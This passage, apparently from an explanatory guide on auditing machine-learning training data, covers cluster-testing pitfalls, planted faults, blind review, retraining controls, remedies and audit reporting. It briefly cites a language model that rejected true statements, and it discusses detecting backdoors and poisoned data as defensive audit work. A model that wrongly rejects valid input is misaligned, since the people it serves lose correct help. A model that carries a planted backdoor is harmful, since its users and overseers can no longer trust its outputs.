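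Maps distort distances, so the auditor should measure separation in the original vectors. One simple measure is the average share of each member's ten nearest neighbours that also belong to the cluster. For 20 pictures in a class of 1,000, chance alone would give about 2%, so a share of 60% would mean the pictures really lie close together.

An ordinary significance test can't show whether a cluster is a real group, because the clustering has already put similar examples together. Suppose 100 numbers come from one bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and k-means splits them near the middle. The means of the two halves differ by about 1.6. If two groups of 50 had been chosen in advance, as a standard test requires, their means would typically differ by about 0.2. The test therefore gives overwhelming evidence for two groups where there is only one. *Inference conditional on selection*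 (2026), a review of such problems, calls this use of the same data to choose a question and answer it "double dipping".

*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) reports far too many false positives from ordinary tests on 2,000 simulated datasets without clusters. Splitting the data didn't help, because clustering one half and assigning each example in the other half to its nearest cluster again puts low numbers in one group and high numbers in the other.

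Their solution is to compare the observed gap only with gaps in datasets that would have produced the same clusters. A gap of 1.6 is then unremarkable. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to clusters in a network's representations and tests whether they differ in a chosen feature of the original input. The theory assumes bell-shaped noise and a network trained on other data, so it could apply to an independent embedding model but not to a suspect model trained on the data under audit.

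Even a valid test shows only that two groups differ. Auditors can often learn more by describing the suspected fault in words and collecting new examples that fit the description, as Johnson and colleagues did for slices. For example, an auditor who suspects that a sticker affects the model's answers can add it to new pictures and see whether the answers change.

### Planting faults on purpose

To estimate recall, the auditor can add faults to a copy of the data and count how many the pipeline finds. The planted faults should resemble the suspected ones and stay out of the real training set. For backdoors, the auditor must also train a temporary model on the altered copy, because the existing model wasn't trained on the planted trigger. The number of planted examples matters too, since Activation Clustering behaves differently when poison makes up 5% of a class than when it makes up half.

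If the audit finds 90 of 100 planted faults, its true recall for such faults is probably between 83% and 94%. The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults the audit missed. For example, if the audit finds 80% of the planted faults and people confirm 40 real ones among its flags, the data contain about 50 real faults, and the audit missed about 10. This assumes the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones.

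Label errors are often hard to detect automatically. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) tested its SelfClean method on planted and real label errors. With 5% planted errors, its average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) was 54% on everyday photographs, 88% on X-rays and 14% on photographs of skin conditions. On ImageNet photographs, where earlier reviewers had found wrong labels in 4.4% of the images they checked, it was below 9%.

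Their planted near-duplicates show why one measure isn't enough. On the X-rays, SelfClean had an AUROC of 0.985 but an average precision of only 0.4%. A set of 10,000 images has about 50 million pairs, so a true duplicate that ranks above 98.5% of them still has about 750,000 pairs ahead of it. Some top-ranked X-ray pairs also appeared to be real duplicates that the researchers hadn't planted. These were scored as false alarms, so the method was somewhat better than its score.

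### Blind review

People who know that an algorithm has flagged an example may look harder for something wrong with it. Gröger and colleagues therefore mixed 50 top-ranked images with 50 random ones and hid the ranks. Crowd workers judged the ImageNet and food photographs, and medical experts judged two sets of skin photographs, DDI and Fitzpatrick17k. The table shows how many images they considered faulty.

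| Dataset and fault | Of the 50 top-ranked images | Of the 50 random images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, wrong label | 36% | 0% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, wrong label | 54% | 12% |
| Food-101N, wrong label | 72% | 34% |
| DDI, wrong label | 22% | 32% |
| ImageNet, image doesn't belong | 62% | 48% |

For DDI, the experts found more wrong labels among the random images than the 22% they found among the flagged ones, though the difference could be chance. Without that comparison, the 22% would look like a modest success. In the last row, the reviewers thought that nearly half of the random ImageNet photographs didn't belong in the dataset, which suggests a problem with the question. They may have understood "irrelevant" more broadly than the researchers intended.

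A suspicious cluster should be compared with random examples from the same class, since some classes have many more errors than others. Fifty examples from the cluster and fifty random ones are enough to reveal a large difference, but a difference between error rates of 22% and 12% could easily be chance. At least two people should judge each example. The medical experts' agreement on wrong labels was only 0.55 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.97 for near-duplicates.

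Blind review can't rule out poisoning in a cluster, because an attacker can alter an image too subtly for people to notice and leave its label correct.

### Retraining without the cluster

For a suspected backdoor, the most informative experiment is Activation Clustering's retraining test, in which the auditor trains a new model without the suspicious examples and checks how it labels them. For other faults, the auditor usually compares the model's performance before and after removal. This comparison needs a control, because removing any examples changes the model, and so does retraining. To measure the effect of retraining alone, *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) trained five more models with the same data and settings.

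An auditor can test whether removing flagged examples helps by comparing it with removing an equal number of random examples. Peng, Ju and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *MM-DataLoop* while improving the training data of a small text-and-image model. Removing 9,967 flagged examples raised the average score on five tests by 0.49 points. Three random deletions of the same size raised it by 0.28 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.276. The 0.21-point difference is within the ordinary variation between random deletions. If single runs of both kinds vary that much, the auditor would need about 27 of each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

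In *Data filtering methods for training language models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) made the same comparison on three collections of Russian text, using confident learning to choose which examples to remove. The last three columns show F1 scores averaged over the classes.

| Task | Training examples | Removed | All data | Flagged removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions | 49,123 | 3.7% | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
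| Judging grammar and sense | 8,524 | 18.4% | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 |
| Deciding whether one text follows from another | 2,337 | 35.5% | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 |

On the smallest collection, removing the flagged examples worked far better than removing random ones, but the gain over keeping everything was only 0.013. Each random deletion had only one run, and with such a small collection, an unlucky draw could explain part of the gap between flagged and random removal.

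In the grammar task, 1,289 of the 1,567 flagged sentences came from the smaller class, "unacceptable", and the score fell after the flagged sentences were removed. Some of this drop may come from the changed class balance. A better control would remove random examples, matching the number flagged in each class, so that the two datasets differ only in which examples they contain.

Average scores can also fail to show that a clean-up worked. Removing a backdoor hardly changes accuracy on ordinary inputs, and removing a few hundred wrong labels from a large dataset may not change it measurably. When Gröger and colleagues removed suspected faults from the training sets of five image collections, the typical change in F1 was between −0.7 and +0.4 points. The auditor should therefore also measure the behaviour that the fault is supposed to cause.

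### Choosing a remedy

In the example of a million training examples, acting on all 10,940 flags without further checks would have these effects:

| Remedy | Faulty examples | Sound examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | 50 of 1,000 remain | 9,990 are gone |
| Relabel automatically | At best, 50 still have a wrong label | 9,990 now have a wrong label |
| Down-weight by the chance of a fault | 950 keep 91% of their weight | 9,990 lose 9% of their weight |
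| Keep | All 1,000 remain | None are lost |

Automatic relabeling would be the worst choice, because it would increase the number of wrong labels tenfold. Down-weighting would barely reduce the faults' effect, since each flagged example has a 91% chance of being sound. At one minute per flag, a person could check them all in about 182 hours, and the auditor could then act only on confirmed faults.

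The right remedy also depends on the fault. The auditor should remove confirmed poison, and can reasonably remove the whole cluster when the evidence is strong, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor. For the same reason, down-weighting is a poor remedy for poison. It makes more sense for doubtful labels, where the harm is roughly proportional to the weight. Relabeling works only when a person can determine the right label. For duplicates, the auditor can keep one copy or a few.

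A spurious correlation can come from the mixture of examples even when each example is correct. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied a language model that rejected true statements because its training data contained many examples of rejecting false ones. Removing some of those examples reduced the problem, and so did adding examples in which the model accepts true statements. Adding examples keeps the data that teaches the model to correct false statements, but someone has to write or collect the new examples.

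### What over-removal costs

Losing 9,990 good examples out of a million would matter little if they were spread evenly, but if half of them came from a rare group of 5,000, that group would almost disappear from the data.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much rare examples contribute. They defined the memorisation of a training example as

P(correct | trained with it) − P(correct | trained without it),

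where "correct" means that the model gives the recorded label. If a model recognises a photograph of a hairless cat 90% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the value is 0.7. A mislabeled picture can have the same value, since a model will usually give the wrong label only if it has seen it. The measure therefore can't separate rare examples from errors.

To estimate these values for ImageNet, the researchers trained 2,000 models on random subsets of the data. About 32% of the training images had a value of at least 0.3, and these included both unusual pictures and mislabelled ones. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing an equal number of random images, so the memorised images contributed more to accuracy than typical ones despite the errors among them.

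Deleting one unusual but valid picture can make the model worse at recognising similar pictures, while the average score hardly changes. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, on which accuracy depended strongly on a memorised training image. For 1,298 of them, it depended strongly on only one.

Gröger and colleagues found no sign that SelfClean singled out under-represented groups when ranking images as not belonging in the dataset. They compared skin types in two collections, and sex, race and ethnicity in a collection of chest X-rays. The AUROC for most groups was close to 0.5, though it was 0.56 for women in the X-rays. The check didn't cover flags for wrong labels. The researchers also warn that a flag alone isn't a reason to remove an image, since the image may show a rare disease.

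Removing data can affect more than the groups it targets. *Privacy Ripple Effects* describes models that could reproduce email addresses from their training data. After the researchers removed those addresses and retrained, the new models reproduced other addresses that the original models had nearly memorised. The auditor should therefore count the planned deletions by class, source and known group, then test the new model on each of these as well as on average.

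### What the audit report should record

Another team can repeat an audit only if the report includes the choices that produced the cluster. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting software versions and settings, the range of settings tried, and any later analysis that was prompted by exploring a map. If an auditor tried 24 settings and reports only the one with a striking cluster, readers can't tell how easily such a cluster could arise by chance.

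| Part of the audit | What to record |
|---|---|
| Data | Exact version, filters, and an identifier for every flagged example |
| Model | Saved copy, training settings and seeds |
| Representation | Layer, pooling method and any rescaling |
| Clustering | Reduction method, distance measure, algorithm, k or other settings, and seeds |
| Decision rule | Thresholds, and whether the auditor chose them before seeing the results |
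| Checks | Results of every run, including failures, with the controls beside them |
| Review | Instructions, number of reviewers, their agreement and individual judgements |
| Remedy | Number of examples changed in each group, and the new model's results |

Tamang gives the exact code version and all five seeds, and keeps an unexplained run in the averages even though its accuracy on clean X-rays was only 46.8%. Before any clusters were read, *One note in three* defined a good result as 6 to 16 clusters, none with more than 45% of the findings. None of its 24 settings met this standard, and the paper reports that alongside the clusters it used.

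The auditor should also store the removed examples and the original labels separately and securely, so the team can restore them if a later check shows that the cluster was a rare but valid group.
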